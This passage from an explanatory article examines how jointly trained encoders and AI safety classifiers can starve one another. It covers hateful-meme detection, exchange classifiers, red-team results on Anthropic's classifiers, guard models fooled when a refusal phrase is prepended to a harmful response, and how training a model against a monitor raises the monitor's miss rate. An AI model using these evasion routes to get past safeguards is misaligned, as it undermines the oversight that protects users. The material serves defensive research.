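| VGG-Sound, sound | 45.15% | 43.44% |
| VGG-Sound, video | 23.17% | 15.56% |
| UCF101, images | 77.08% | 75.66% |
| UCF101, optical flow | 74.99% | 48.08% |

All four encoders got worse, but by very different amounts. The optical-flow encoder was nearly as accurate as the image encoder when trained alone, yet it lost more than a third of its accuracy in joint training. An input can therefore be crowded out even when it is only slightly weaker. These figures are for a linear head; with an attention layer as the head, the optical-flow encoder scored only 7.72%. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, didn't solve the problem either. The video encoder on VGG-Sound stayed below its solo accuracy with all six optimisers tested.

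The head can cause the same problem even when the encoders are fully trained. In another test on UCF101, Du and colleagues trained each encoder alone, froze both, and trained a linear head on their combined features. They then split the head in two and tested each half with its encoder. The image half scored 68.2% and the optical-flow half 52.9%, compared with 77.1% and 75.0% for the original single-input networks. The encoders had not changed, so the entire drop in accuracy came from training the head jointly.

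Later experiments found the same pattern, although the size of the loss varies a lot. *AIM* (Shen, Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports that joint training on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of action videos, lowered the video encoder's accuracy from 37.78% to 30.42% and the sound encoder's from 60.44% to 58.61%. On CREMA-D, recordings of people speaking with different emotions, the video encoder's accuracy fell only from 68.15% to 66.59%. *MMPareto* (Wei and Hu, 2024) also used CREMA-D but reports a fall from 56.05% to 36.56% for the video encoder. Video was the stronger input on CREMA-D in *AIM* and the weaker one in *MMPareto*, so the outcome depends on the set-up as well as the data.

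Joint training can also weaken the stronger input. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, isolated the text pathway of a network that combined several inputs through attention. Text was the best single input, but in one setting its accuracy fell from 74.9% to 56.4% after fusion.

### How a small early lead becomes permanent

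In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) derive a similar result from gradient descent itself, for a much simpler network. Each encoder has a single layer, the network adds the encoders' features together, and the head is fixed. Every class has one characteristic feature in each input. In a small share of cases, which they call insufficient, an input's signal for the right class is too faint to use.

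Early in training, a feature grows at a rate proportional to the square, or a higher power, of its current strength. Suppose it is the square, and one input's feature starts at 0.011 while the other's starts at 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second is only at about 0.1, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold lead. The loss then starts to fall, and the gradient falls with it, so the second feature has little chance to catch up.

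A network is more likely to learn a class from the input with the stronger signal, but the random starting weights also matter, and there is some chance that it will learn a given class from a much weaker input. The gaps in what an encoder learns can therefore be limited to certain classes. When Huang and colleagues trained a network to classify items from pictures and text, the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero on classes such as "fabric" and "business", which an image-only network could recognise to some extent.

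They prove that each single-input network's error on new data is about the share of cases where its own signal is insufficient. The joint network's error is roughly the average of those two shares, weighted by how often each input wins. Suppose the sound is insufficient in 1% of cases and the video in 5%, and each wins half of the classes. Neither input backs up the other, so the joint network fails in about 3% of cases, three times as often as a network that uses only the sound. If both encoders had learned every class, the network should fail only when both signals were insufficient. That would be 0.05% of cases if the two were unrelated, which is the rate given by the multiplication argument.

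The theorem understates combined accuracy. In Wei and Hu's experiment on CREMA-D, the joint network scored 66.13%, compared with 61.69% for the best single-input network, even though the joint network's video encoder had deteriorated badly. A network can therefore have a good combined score even when one of its encoders is poorly trained.

### Adding a loss for each input

The most direct remedy is to keep the joint loss and add a separate loss for each input:

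total loss = joint loss + loss from input 1 + … + loss from input n

Giving each encoder its own small classifier keeps its correction from disappearing when another encoder does well. This is close to the blended objective that ensemble researchers use. Wei and Hu compared this method with others on the CREMA-D dataset.

| Training | Sound alone | Video alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 61.69% | 56.05% | – |
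| One joint loss | 59.27% | 36.56% | 66.13% |
| Joint loss plus a loss per input | 63.44% | 51.34% | 71.10% |
| MMPareto | 65.46% | 55.24% | 75.13% |

The added losses completely restored the sound encoder, mostly restored the video encoder, and improved the combined result. But per-input losses do not reliably improve combined results. When Du and colleagues added them, combined accuracy rose from 49.5% to 49.9% on VGG-Sound but fell from 82.3% to 81.3% on UCF101.

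This may happen because the two kinds of loss can pull an encoder in different directions. Wei and Hu measured the angle between the gradients of the joint loss and the video loss and found that they often conflicted, especially early in training. Suppose that, for two of the encoder's weights, the joint gradient is (1, 0) and the video gradient is (−1, 2). Their sum is (0, 2), so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the video loss but doesn't change the joint loss.

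In such cases, MMPareto finds the weighted average of the two gradients that is closest to zero. Here that average is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it reduces both losses. The method then stretches the average to at least the length of the plain sum, because Wei and Hu found that shorter steps led to solutions that generalised worse. If the gradients don't conflict, it adds them. On Kinetics-Sounds, both encoders were more accurate than separately trained ones. On CREMA-D, the video encoder came within a percentage point of one trained separately.

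### Teachers, turns and hidden inputs

Distillation trains one network to imitate another. Du and colleagues first trained a teacher on each input alone, then trained the joint network with a penalty for any difference between its encoders' features and the teachers'. On VGG-Sound, the video encoder reached 24.4% accuracy and the sound encoder 45.9%, both slightly better than when trained alone, and combined accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.5%. On Kinetics-400, a larger set of action videos, the sound encoder recovered only part of the accuracy it had lost in joint training. The developer has to train the teachers first, and the joint network may learn paired features less well. In their theory, distillation makes the network learn single-input features earlier, and the guarantee covers only paired features strong enough to be learned anyway.

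*Multimodal Representation Learning by Alternating Unimodal Adaptation* (Zhang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids the shared error by using only one input at each training step. All encoders share a head, and the method adjusts the head's updates so that learning from one input doesn't overwrite what the head learned from another. When several inputs are available at test time, the method gives more weight to the more confident predictions. On CREMA-D, the video encoder reached 64.91% accuracy, compared with 55.48% when trained separately, and combined accuracy was 79.70%. However, when Shen and colleagues tested the same method, all four encoders stayed below their solo accuracy.

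Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared head captures interactions between the inputs. It may capture some, but the loss is never computed on two inputs together, so the network cannot learn an exclusive-or this way. The method improves performance on each input alone but loses features that depend entirely on the combination.

Input dropout randomly hides a whole input during training, so the network sometimes has to rely on the other. Du and colleagues found that it raised combined accuracy on VGG-Sound from 49.46% to 51.37%, while ordinary dropout of single units gave 49.83%. Wei and colleagues hide only the input that is doing better, and hide it more often the further ahead it is. This raised combined accuracy on CREMA-D from 66.9% to 75.1% and added about 1% to the training time. Dropping whole members did not improve the accuracy of jointly trained ensembles, perhaps because their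 members all read the same input.

Another approach shrinks the stronger encoder's gradient to slow its learning, but this can make that encoder less accurate. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on Kinetics-Sounds, one such method raised the video encoder's accuracy from 30.42% to 34.55% but lowered the sound encoder's from 58.61% to 55.83%. Their own method, AIM, gives extra training to the parameters that lag behind within each encoder. Each of its encoders exceeded its solo accuracy or came within about half a percentage point of it, and combined accuracy on CREMA-D rose from 67.47% to 81.32%.

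### Combining separately trained models

A developer can also train each model alone and average their predictions. This preserves solo performance because the models are trained separately, but the effect on combined accuracy depends on how much the task relies on paired features. On UCF101, averaging scored 86.8%, better than joint training or any of the remedies that Du and colleagues compared it with. On VGG-Sound it scored 46.1%, below the joint network's 49.5%. The difference was larger on ten Kinetics-400 classes chosen because joint training did unusually well on them. There, the joint network's mean accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 46.3% for averaging, even though the sound-only network scored only 1%.

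Du and colleagues suggest a quick way to choose. The developer trains each encoder alone, freezes both, and compares a linear head trained on their combined features with an average of their separate predictions. If the head does better, the task benefits from interactions between the inputs. On VGG-Sound, the head scored 51.0%, beating both averaging and ordinary joint training. The frozen encoders keep everything they learned alone, but to use one without the other, the developer also has to keep its original classifier, since half of a jointly trained head may work poorly by itself.

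### Removing an input at test time

Most of the solo scores so far come from a new classifier trained on a frozen encoder. They measure what the encoder has learned, but not what happens when a running system loses an input. Zhang and colleagues tested that loss more directly on Food-101, which pairs pictures of food with text. They switched off one input and used the part of the trained network that handled the other.

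| Training | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly | 3.51% | 86.02% | 86.32% |
| Separately | 58.46% | 85.19% | 90.21% |
| In turn | 69.60% | 86.47% | 93.33% |

The joint network looks only slightly worse than the separately trained pair when both inputs are present. Without the text, it is almost useless, while the separately trained image network still gets more than half the answers right.

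The image encoder may not be the only reason for the 3.51%. *SiMO* (2026), which studies perception systems that must keep working with a single sensor, points out that a head built for combined features may not suit the features of one input. On CREMA-D, a jointly trained video encoder scored 36.56% when Wei and Hu gave it a new classifier, but 18.68% when Zhang and colleagues used part of the joint head. Separately trained video networks scored about 56% in both experiments. The experiments differ in other ways, but a new classifier may recover a good part of the loss. Training one takes time, though, so it wouldn't help a system that has to continue immediately after a failure.

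Food-101 is an extreme case. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) trained networks on all inputs, removed the image at test time, and compared them with networks trained without it. Across 27 combinations of network and dataset, the gap in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged 4.74 points and ranged from 0.08 to 20.29. The gap tended to be larger in networks whose inputs interact more, such as those using cross-attention.

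Wei and colleagues randomly blanked 10% or more of the sound and video inputs at test time, and networks trained with input dropout did better than ordinary joint networks in most cases. These failures were mild, since a blanked sound track usually still came with its video.

Separate training doesn't guarantee that a combination will stay accurate when inputs are missing. Zhang and colleagues also hid parts of a dataset of emotional conversations in both training and testing. When they raised the share of missing inputs from 10% to 70%, the accuracy of separately trained models that combined their predictions fell from 72.95% to 45.07%. With models trained in turn and more weight given to confident predictions, accuracy at 70% missing was 55.89%. *Lluna* (2026) reports that a combination of pretrained single-input models can become less accurate than one remaining model used alone, even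 when that model's input is intact. The combining rule therefore has to account for which inputs are missing.

### What a starved safeguard would look like

The closest equivalent in AI safety would be adding the scores of a prompt classifier and an output classifier and training both on one loss. The prompt classifier might learn faster, because dangerous prompts often contain obvious words. Once it recognises most of the harmful training examples, the output classifier gets little correction on them and may never learn to recognise the dangerous replies. An attacker who disguises the request could then get past the prompt classifier, and the output classifier would have to catch the reply alone, which it had rarely had to do in training.

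The severity of this effect in safeguards is uncertain. Their inputs probably overlap more than sound and video do, since a reply and the model's activations both depend on the prompt. With more overlap, joint training can reduce the loss without learning the same information from each input, which could make starvation worse. A simple probe on fixed activations has no encoder to starve, but the frozen-encoder test on UCF101 suggests that jointly training even just the last layer can make a probe less accurate when used alone.

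Training each encoder on the task before joint training may offer some protection. When Du and colleagues did this on VGG-Sound, the video encoder stayed at 21.86% or better, compared with 15.56% when they started joint training from scratch. A guard model that can already recognise harm might similarly lose little when a developer fine-tunes it as part of a stack. General pretraining seems to protect less, since the network that scored 3.51% on Food-101 used a large pretrained encoder.

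The remedies are also less certain to carry over to safeguards. *MOSAIC* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested them on single classification tasks with sound and video. Guard models are usually transformers, and Shen and colleagues found the remedies generally less effective on transformers. On a three-input sentiment dataset, AIM raised combined accuracy from 76.96% to 79.51%, a much smaller gain than on CREMA-D. These results also report only accuracy, while a safeguard developer would need the miss rate at a fixed rate of false alarms.

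No published study appears to have looked for a starved layer in a jointly trained safeguard stack. A developer could check for one by running the removal test against the solo-trained baseline described earlier, first with the full stack's threshold and then with one reset for solo use. If resetting the threshold restores the layer's performance, the layer had learned to recognise the harm and only its threshold was wrong for solo use.

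If performance stays low, the developer can freeze the layer and train a new classifier on its features. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026) notes that similar studies had not run the same test, for comparison, on an untrained encoder with the same starting weights. A classifier can get some answers right using random features, so a score above chance doesn't prove that the layer learned anything.

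These checks could also run during training. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) argues that most methods measure imbalance using signals tied to the joint loss, such as gradient sizes, which the imbalance itself can distort. It uses separate probes instead. Whatever the method, the developer should report results for each type of harm, including the joint miss rate, because a layer that has learned nothing about one type can still have a good average.

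## Harms that no single signal reveals

Starvation matters only if the neglected layer could have learned to recognise the harm by itself. A layer that reads only one signal can't do this when the harm shows only in the combination of signals, as in the exclusive-or example. This is the best argument for training on the combined verdict.

### Memes that are hateful only as a whole

A meme is a picture with a caption, and its meaning often depends on both. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset of 10,000 memes built around this property. The paper illustrates it with a mild insult, the caption "love the way you smell today" over a photo of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the meme harmless, and so does changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". For each hateful meme, annotators looked for both kinds of harmless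 variant, changing as little as possible.

A classifier that processes only captions gets the same "smell" compliment with the skunk and with the roses, so it must misclassify one of those memes. A classifier that processes only pictures has the same problem with the two skunk memes. Suppose a text layer and an image layer each train alone on the three memes. One of the two memes with the "smell" compliment is an insult, so the text layer learns to score the compliment 0.5, and it scores the remark about skunks 0. The image layer scores the skunk 0.5 and the roses 0. The two scores add up to 1 for the insult and 0.5 for each harmless variant, so a threshold of 0.75 separates the insult from the harmless memes.

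A stack that blocks on any single alarm can't separate the insulting meme from its harmless variants, because whichever layer flags the insult also flags a harmless variant. Joint training can't fix this, because the limit comes from each layer's inputs and the way the stack combines their outputs. Adding the layers' scores also has limits. If the skunk appeared with the caption from another insulting meme, the total score would again be 1, whether or not the new combination was an insult.

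In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, 10% are hateful in the picture or the caption alone, and 50% are harmless, so guessing gets 50% right.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Average of a picture model's and a text model's scores | 63.2% |
| One classifier on the two models' joined features | 61.5% |
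| Best combined model | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

Neither averaging the scores nor training one classifier on the joined features improved much on the text alone. The larger gains came from networks in which the words and parts of the picture interact from an early stage. A joint loss therefore has to be paired with a network that can represent the combination.

Later work has widened the gap between text and combined models. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports 63.2% for a text-only model, about the same as in 2020, and 80.1% for its best combined model. Its picture-only model reached 75.1%, but the pictures include the captions, which the model can probably read. On a set of memes about COVID-19, the text-only model reached 79.0% and the best combined model 89.4%, so a single signal can reveal much more when the harm is of a different kind.

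*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 80.2% on Hateful Memes with a fairly small model and lists rivals at about 81%. These papers use different test splits, so the scores can't be used to rank the systems. Xu and colleagues also found that training two tasks with a shared loss can lower accuracy. A model trained to write an explanation and a label together got 67.0% right, compared with 72.2% for the same model trained on labels alone.

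### Recognising the parts without recognising the harm

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,187 pairs of a photo and a text, and had people label the photo, the text and the pair separately. One pair combines a photo of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". When the photo, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models classified about 90% of the pairs correctly. When only the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to 20–55%. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged both the photo and the text correctly, so a better image layer or text layer would not have helped.

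Palaskar and colleagues found no text-image pair in which the picture made a clearly unsafe text acceptable, so safety labels don't behave like a pure exclusive-or. A text layer alone can therefore be enough for harms that are clear from the text, though it is useless against others.

These were general-purpose models with no special training for the task. Asking them to assess the photo, then the text, then the two together helped some weaker models but hardly changed the stronger ones. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) found a similar gap between perception and judgement on 60 pairs of matched inputs, each with one safe and one unsafe. Three models perceived the hazard correctly in 48 to 51 of the pairs but gave both inputs the right safety verdict in only 15 to 28. Some of that shortfall may come from a poorly placed threshold, because the models' scores still ranked unsafe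 inputs above safe ones fairly well.

Training a safeguard on labels for whole combinations can close much of the gap in detecting harms that no single input reveals. For *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) made sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on whole sets, each paired with a short analysis and a safety label.

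| System | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four commercial moderation services | 10–30% | 83–97% |
| Llama Guard 4, a guard model | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| The 8B model before training | 45.0% | 96.2% |
| The 8B model after training | 92.0% | 90.2% |

The commercial services accept one image at a time, so the researchers merged each set into a single picture for them. That put the services at a disadvantage, since merging also lowered GPT-5.4's catch rate to 58.5%. The trained model had an advantage because its training and test sets came from the same process. Even so, its catch rate doubled, and it stayed competitive with much larger models on two outside tests of single images, so learning to recognise combinations did not noticeably damage its judgement of individual pictures.

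*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators with 11,024 harmful requests. In 1,450 of them, every input is harmless alone. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how common combination harms are in practice. A developer would need to sample real traffic to learn the true share.

### When the prompt and the response are separate signals

Harmful combinations can be as hard to spot in text as in pictures. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) groups messages from the gaming platform into 50-line conversations because the same message can be innocent in one conversation and part of grooming in another. Safeguard stacks usually use separate layers to check the prompt and the response.

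In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven language models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. A layer that reads only the prompt therefore can't determine whether the response will be harmful.

The researchers then trained five safety classifiers on prompts with their responses and tested each one with and without the response. They scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.04 for random flagging here. Given both the prompt and the response, the classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.89. Given the prompt alone, four scored between 0.38 and 0.51, while Llama Guard 3, which had been the best with both, fell from 0.885 to 0.052.

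This is in effect a test of removing one input. Changing the threshold would not improve Llama Guard's result, because the measure already covers every threshold. The test doesn't show how good a prompt layer could be, since Mishra and colleagues didn't train one on prompts alone. They didn't test responses alone either, so the response may reveal much of the harm without the prompt.

### Anthropic's exchange classifier

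Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. The earlier version used an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier that saw only the response. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of that system's weakness to this separation, because some responses look harmless unless read with the prompt.

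*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It judges the prompt first, then judges each new batch of text in the context of everything before it as the model writes its response, and can stop the response partway. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier can often decide early, since theirs reached 85–95% of their full score after reading 30% of the response.

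Anthropic paid testers to look for ways around each system. A single method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
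| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Testers' hours to find such a method | 27 (average) | 100 |
| Share of ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier did better on every measure, but two vulnerabilities is a small sample. It received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the systems were equally vulnerable, the expected number found in it would be about 3.7 of the 15. Two or fewer would occur by chance about 25% of the time. Even that calculation assumes the queries are independent, although one tester may send many of them while developing a single idea.

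The systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the pair. Cunningham and colleagues expect the difference to matter little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The size of the classifiers is a bigger problem. Anthropic built the input classifier and the exchange classifier from the same model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but used a smaller model for the old output classifier. The new system therefore checked responses with a more capable model as well as more context, and it cost about 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues don't report testing a pair with a larger output classifier, which would have separated the two effects. Anthropic's later systems, including a two-stage production version, also checked the whole exchange and had vulnerability rates at least as low, but they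 changed other things too. Given these results and the benchmarks, the added context probably helped, but how much is unknown.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it as the exchange classifier without a joint loss or any other special training. The improvement came from changing one layer's input, so it is not evidence for training several layers together.

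### What remains when a layer fails

Replacing two layers with one also removes a backup. If the exchange classifier goes offline or has a blind spot, no other classifier checks the conversation, and only the model's own refusal training remains.

An invented example with 1,000 harmful exchanges shows the trade-off. In 900, the harm is visible from either the prompt or the response alone, and in the other 100 it is visible only from both together. Suppose each classifier misses 10% of the harms it has enough context to recognise and all of the others. When two classifiers both have enough context to recognise a harm, their misses may be unrelated, or the second may miss 40% of what the first misses, as with layers A and B earlier.

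| Classifiers in the stack | Missed if errors are unrelated | Missed with 40% overlap | Missed after one classifier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only and output-only | 109 | 136 | 190 |
| One exchange classifier | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exchange and output-only | 19 | 46 | 100 or 190 |
| Two exchange classifiers | 10 | 40 | 100 |

The single exchange classifier slightly outperforms the old kind of pair when all the classifiers work, but it catches no harms when it fails. Adding an output-only classifier provides backup for the 900 ordinary harms but not for the 100 combination harms, which require a second layer with the full context. Cunningham and colleagues mention adding an output-only classifier as a possible extra defence but did not test it.

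### Giving several layers the full context

A developer can give two or more layers the whole exchange and score each one on its own verdict during training. Each layer then sees every signal, so it can learn to recognize harm that only the combination reveals, and it can become sufficient alone. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for picture stories whose hateful meaning builds up over several requests. One monitor follows the whole session while the user generates the images, and another checks finished stories that are already circulating.

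Jiang and colleagues trained a guard model, PerceptGuard, to judge each input separately as well as the complete request, with constraints that link the verdicts. It caught 86.1% of the harmful requests in their test, compared with 71.5% for another guard that also reads every kind of input. It had no advantage on openly harmful requests, where the two caught 85.4% and 85.9%. The guards' training differed in several respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using both kinds of verdict. Although PerceptGuard learns several verdicts, it is still a single layer.

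Safeguard layers don't always have the full context. A layer that runs before the model answers can't check the response, and an outside supplier may not receive the whole conversation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* notes that only a provider with access to the full session can monitor it as it develops. If no layer has access to all the signals, a developer has to train some component on the combined verdict to catch these harms, and the stack won't be able to catch them when one of the signals is missing.

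Layers that each see the full context don't need a joint loss, but they can still misunderstand an exchange in the same way, especially if they learned from the same examples. Anthropic's production system, for instance, combines a probe with a separate classifier, and both see the whole exchange. In the experiments behind it, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores from another Constitutional Classifier, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes.

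## Safeguards trained on the output of other safeguards

Safeguards often learn from one another, as Anthropic's probe did. One layer may supply another's training text, labels or reward. The layers don't share a loss, so they can't co-adapt the way jointly trained ensemble members do. But the second layer can still learn to rely on the first layer's usual behavior, or miss the same cases.

### Guard models that learn from refusals

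A developer training a guard model to check responses needs both harmless and harmful responses to dangerous prompts. Models with refusal training supply most of the harmless ones, because they usually decline. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers of the Qwen3Guard family of guard models had base models write the harmful responses, because models with safety training rarely do.

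In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the result in two public training sets for guard models. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

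A guard that checked only whether a response was a refusal, and classified refusals as harmless and everything else as harmful, would be correct for 89% of the responses in WildGuardMix and 93% of those in GR-Train. It would catch every harmful response in WildGuardMix, because all 10,651 refusals there are labelled harmless. A guard therefore can't learn from this dataset that a response can sound like a refusal and still do harm.

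To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses and added a short refusal phrase to the start of each. They tried three phrases and counted a response if at least one phrase changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal.

| Guard model | Training data | Changed by a refusal phrase | Changed by a control sentence |
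|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
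| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

These are shares of all the harmful responses, including those the guard missed even without the refusal phrases. WildGuard-7B caught only 67% of the unmodified responses, so the phrases made it miss more than half of the responses it had caught. A single phrase was enough in each of these cases. On a second test set, adding the phrases to the end of the response changed the verdict in 59% of cases.

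The last two guards in the table, whose figures are close to their controls, were trained on more varied harmless responses. Aegis2 added 5,200 synthetic ones, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of simply declining.

The guards were reacting to more than particular words. When Feng and colleagues cut the phrases into pieces, more complete refusals changed more of WildGuard's verdicts, and a fragment that contained no refusal changed none. The guards also did not always mistake the response for a refusal. Some of them give a separate verdict on whether a response refuses. When a phrase made Qwen3Guard-8B label a harmful response harmless, it also made the guard label the response a refusal only 19% of the time.

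General-purpose models have a similar weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 of them to judge which of two responses was safer when the only difference was an apology at the start of one. The right answer was always a tie, but the apology skewed the judges' preferences by up to 98%. Most judges favoured the apology, one was nearly unaffected, and one preferred the version without it. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models, where adding apologies to one model's responses moved its win rate by more than 2 percentage points for nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 at most. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

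### What the refusal experiments prove

The experiment changed nothing in the response except to add a phrase, so it shows directly that refusal wording can override a guard's judgement of the harm. Feng and colleagues also located part of the cause inside the guards. They froze each guard's weights and trained on-off switches for its attention heads and neurons. One part of the loss favoured settings in which the components left on reproduced the guard's correct verdicts, and another favoured settings in which the components switched off reproduced the mistaken ones. They then permanently disabled the switched-off components, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total.

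Across seven guards, the mean share of verdicts changed by a refusal phrase fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed on average, and the guards could still recognise real refusals. The repair helped some guards more than others. WildGuard-7B's share fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, while GuardReasoner-1B's fell only from 21.71% to 11.70%.

The link between the guards' vulnerability and their training data is only a correlation. The guards trained on the lopsided datasets were the most vulnerable, but they also differ from the Aegis2 guards in other ways, and Feng and colleagues didn't retrain any guard on corrected data. A developer could test whether the data causes the vulnerability by training the same guard twice, once on the original data and once with added examples of responses that begin with a refusal and then give harmful help.

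How much this weakens a stack of safeguards depends on how refusal training fails. If the model complies outright, a guard that looks for refusals will flag the response, though for the poor reason that it contains no refusal. The guard is more likely to miss a response in which refusal training has partly worked, and the model says it won't help but then does.

Suppose refusal training fails on 100 requests, and 20 of the responses are mixtures of this kind. WildGuard-7B would catch about 54 of the 80 plain responses. If the mixtures affect it as much as the most effective phrase did, it would catch only about 6 of the other 20. It would then catch about 60 in total, compared with 67 if the wording made no difference. The loss is small if such mixtures are rare, but the experiments inserted the phrases artificially, so they don't show how often deployed models produce such mixtures. Attackers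 would also have a reason to make them more common.

A guard with this shortcut also depends on how the model refuses. If the developer retrains the model to offer safe alternatives instead of declining, the guard loses its cue and may start to flag harmless responses. Updating the model can therefore make the guard worse, even though the guard hasn't changed and the two were never trained together.

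### How training against a monitor changes what it catches

A safeguard can also supply the training signal for the model it protects. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs in a test and a monitor catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model to avoid outputs the monitor flags, and the training removes exactly those 90. The model now produces only 10 harmful outputs, but the monitor catches none of them.

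The training removed the cases that the monitor could recognise and left the ones it couldn't, without changing the monitor or teaching the model to hide anything. The table compares this result with training on an unrelated signal, which removes 90 outputs regardless of whether the monitor would catch them, and with training that only teaches the model to hide its harm from the monitor.

| Training | Harmful outputs | Caught by the monitor | Let through, monitor on | Let through, monitor off |
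|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Removes what the monitor catches | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Removes 90 on an unrelated signal | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Hides the harm from the monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the monitor already blocks everything it flags, 10 harmful outputs get through both before and after the model is trained against it. The training helps when the monitor fails, because 10 harmful outputs then get through instead of 100. The model has learned to avoid the outputs the monitor would block, so the training can replace the monitor, but using both is no safer than using either alone. Training on an unrelated signal gives the same protection when the monitor is off and lets through only one harmful output when it is on.

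Real training is less exact. It may leave some of the outputs that the monitor catches, and it may also remove some that the monitor misses, because they resemble the others. Let m be the monitor's miss rate before training, r the share of caught outputs that training removes, and s the share of missed outputs that it removes. The new miss rate is:

m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)(1 − r)]

Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful outputs, and training removes 90% of the outputs it catches but only 50% of those it misses. Nine caught outputs and five missed ones remain, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 36%. The miss rate rises whenever training removes a larger share of the caught outputs than of the missed ones. A drop in the share of harmful outputs that the monitor catches after training is therefore not proof that the model has learned to evade it.

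*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a case of this kind of training. The developers used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward for a small language model, Qwen3-4B. With one version of the reward, the model only had to satisfy the guard. The other version also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals. To avoid measuring success with the same guard they had trained against, the developers had two other models judge the answers to 2,000 harmful prompts. These are the results when the model answered without writing out its reasoning first:

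| Measure | Before training | Guard reward only | Guard and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to Qwen3-235B | 52.5% | 0.3% | 13.5% |
| Unsafe according to WildGuard | 35.3% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Refusal rate | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |

When trained only on the guard's reward, the model refused almost everything. The combined reward kept it useful, but the judges gave different estimates of how much harm was left. Qwen3-235B found about 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as WildGuard before training and seven times as many after.

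One possible reason is that the training mostly removed the kinds of harm that guard models recognise, which WildGuard would notice too. The judges' standards may also differ most on borderline answers, which could make up much of what remained. Neither judge is ideal, because an earlier version of Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, and WildGuard was the guard most easily misled by refusal wording. The results don't include the share of the remaining unsafe answers that Qwen3Guard itself would catch, which is the most important figure for judging it as a backup.

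### Frozen and updated probes

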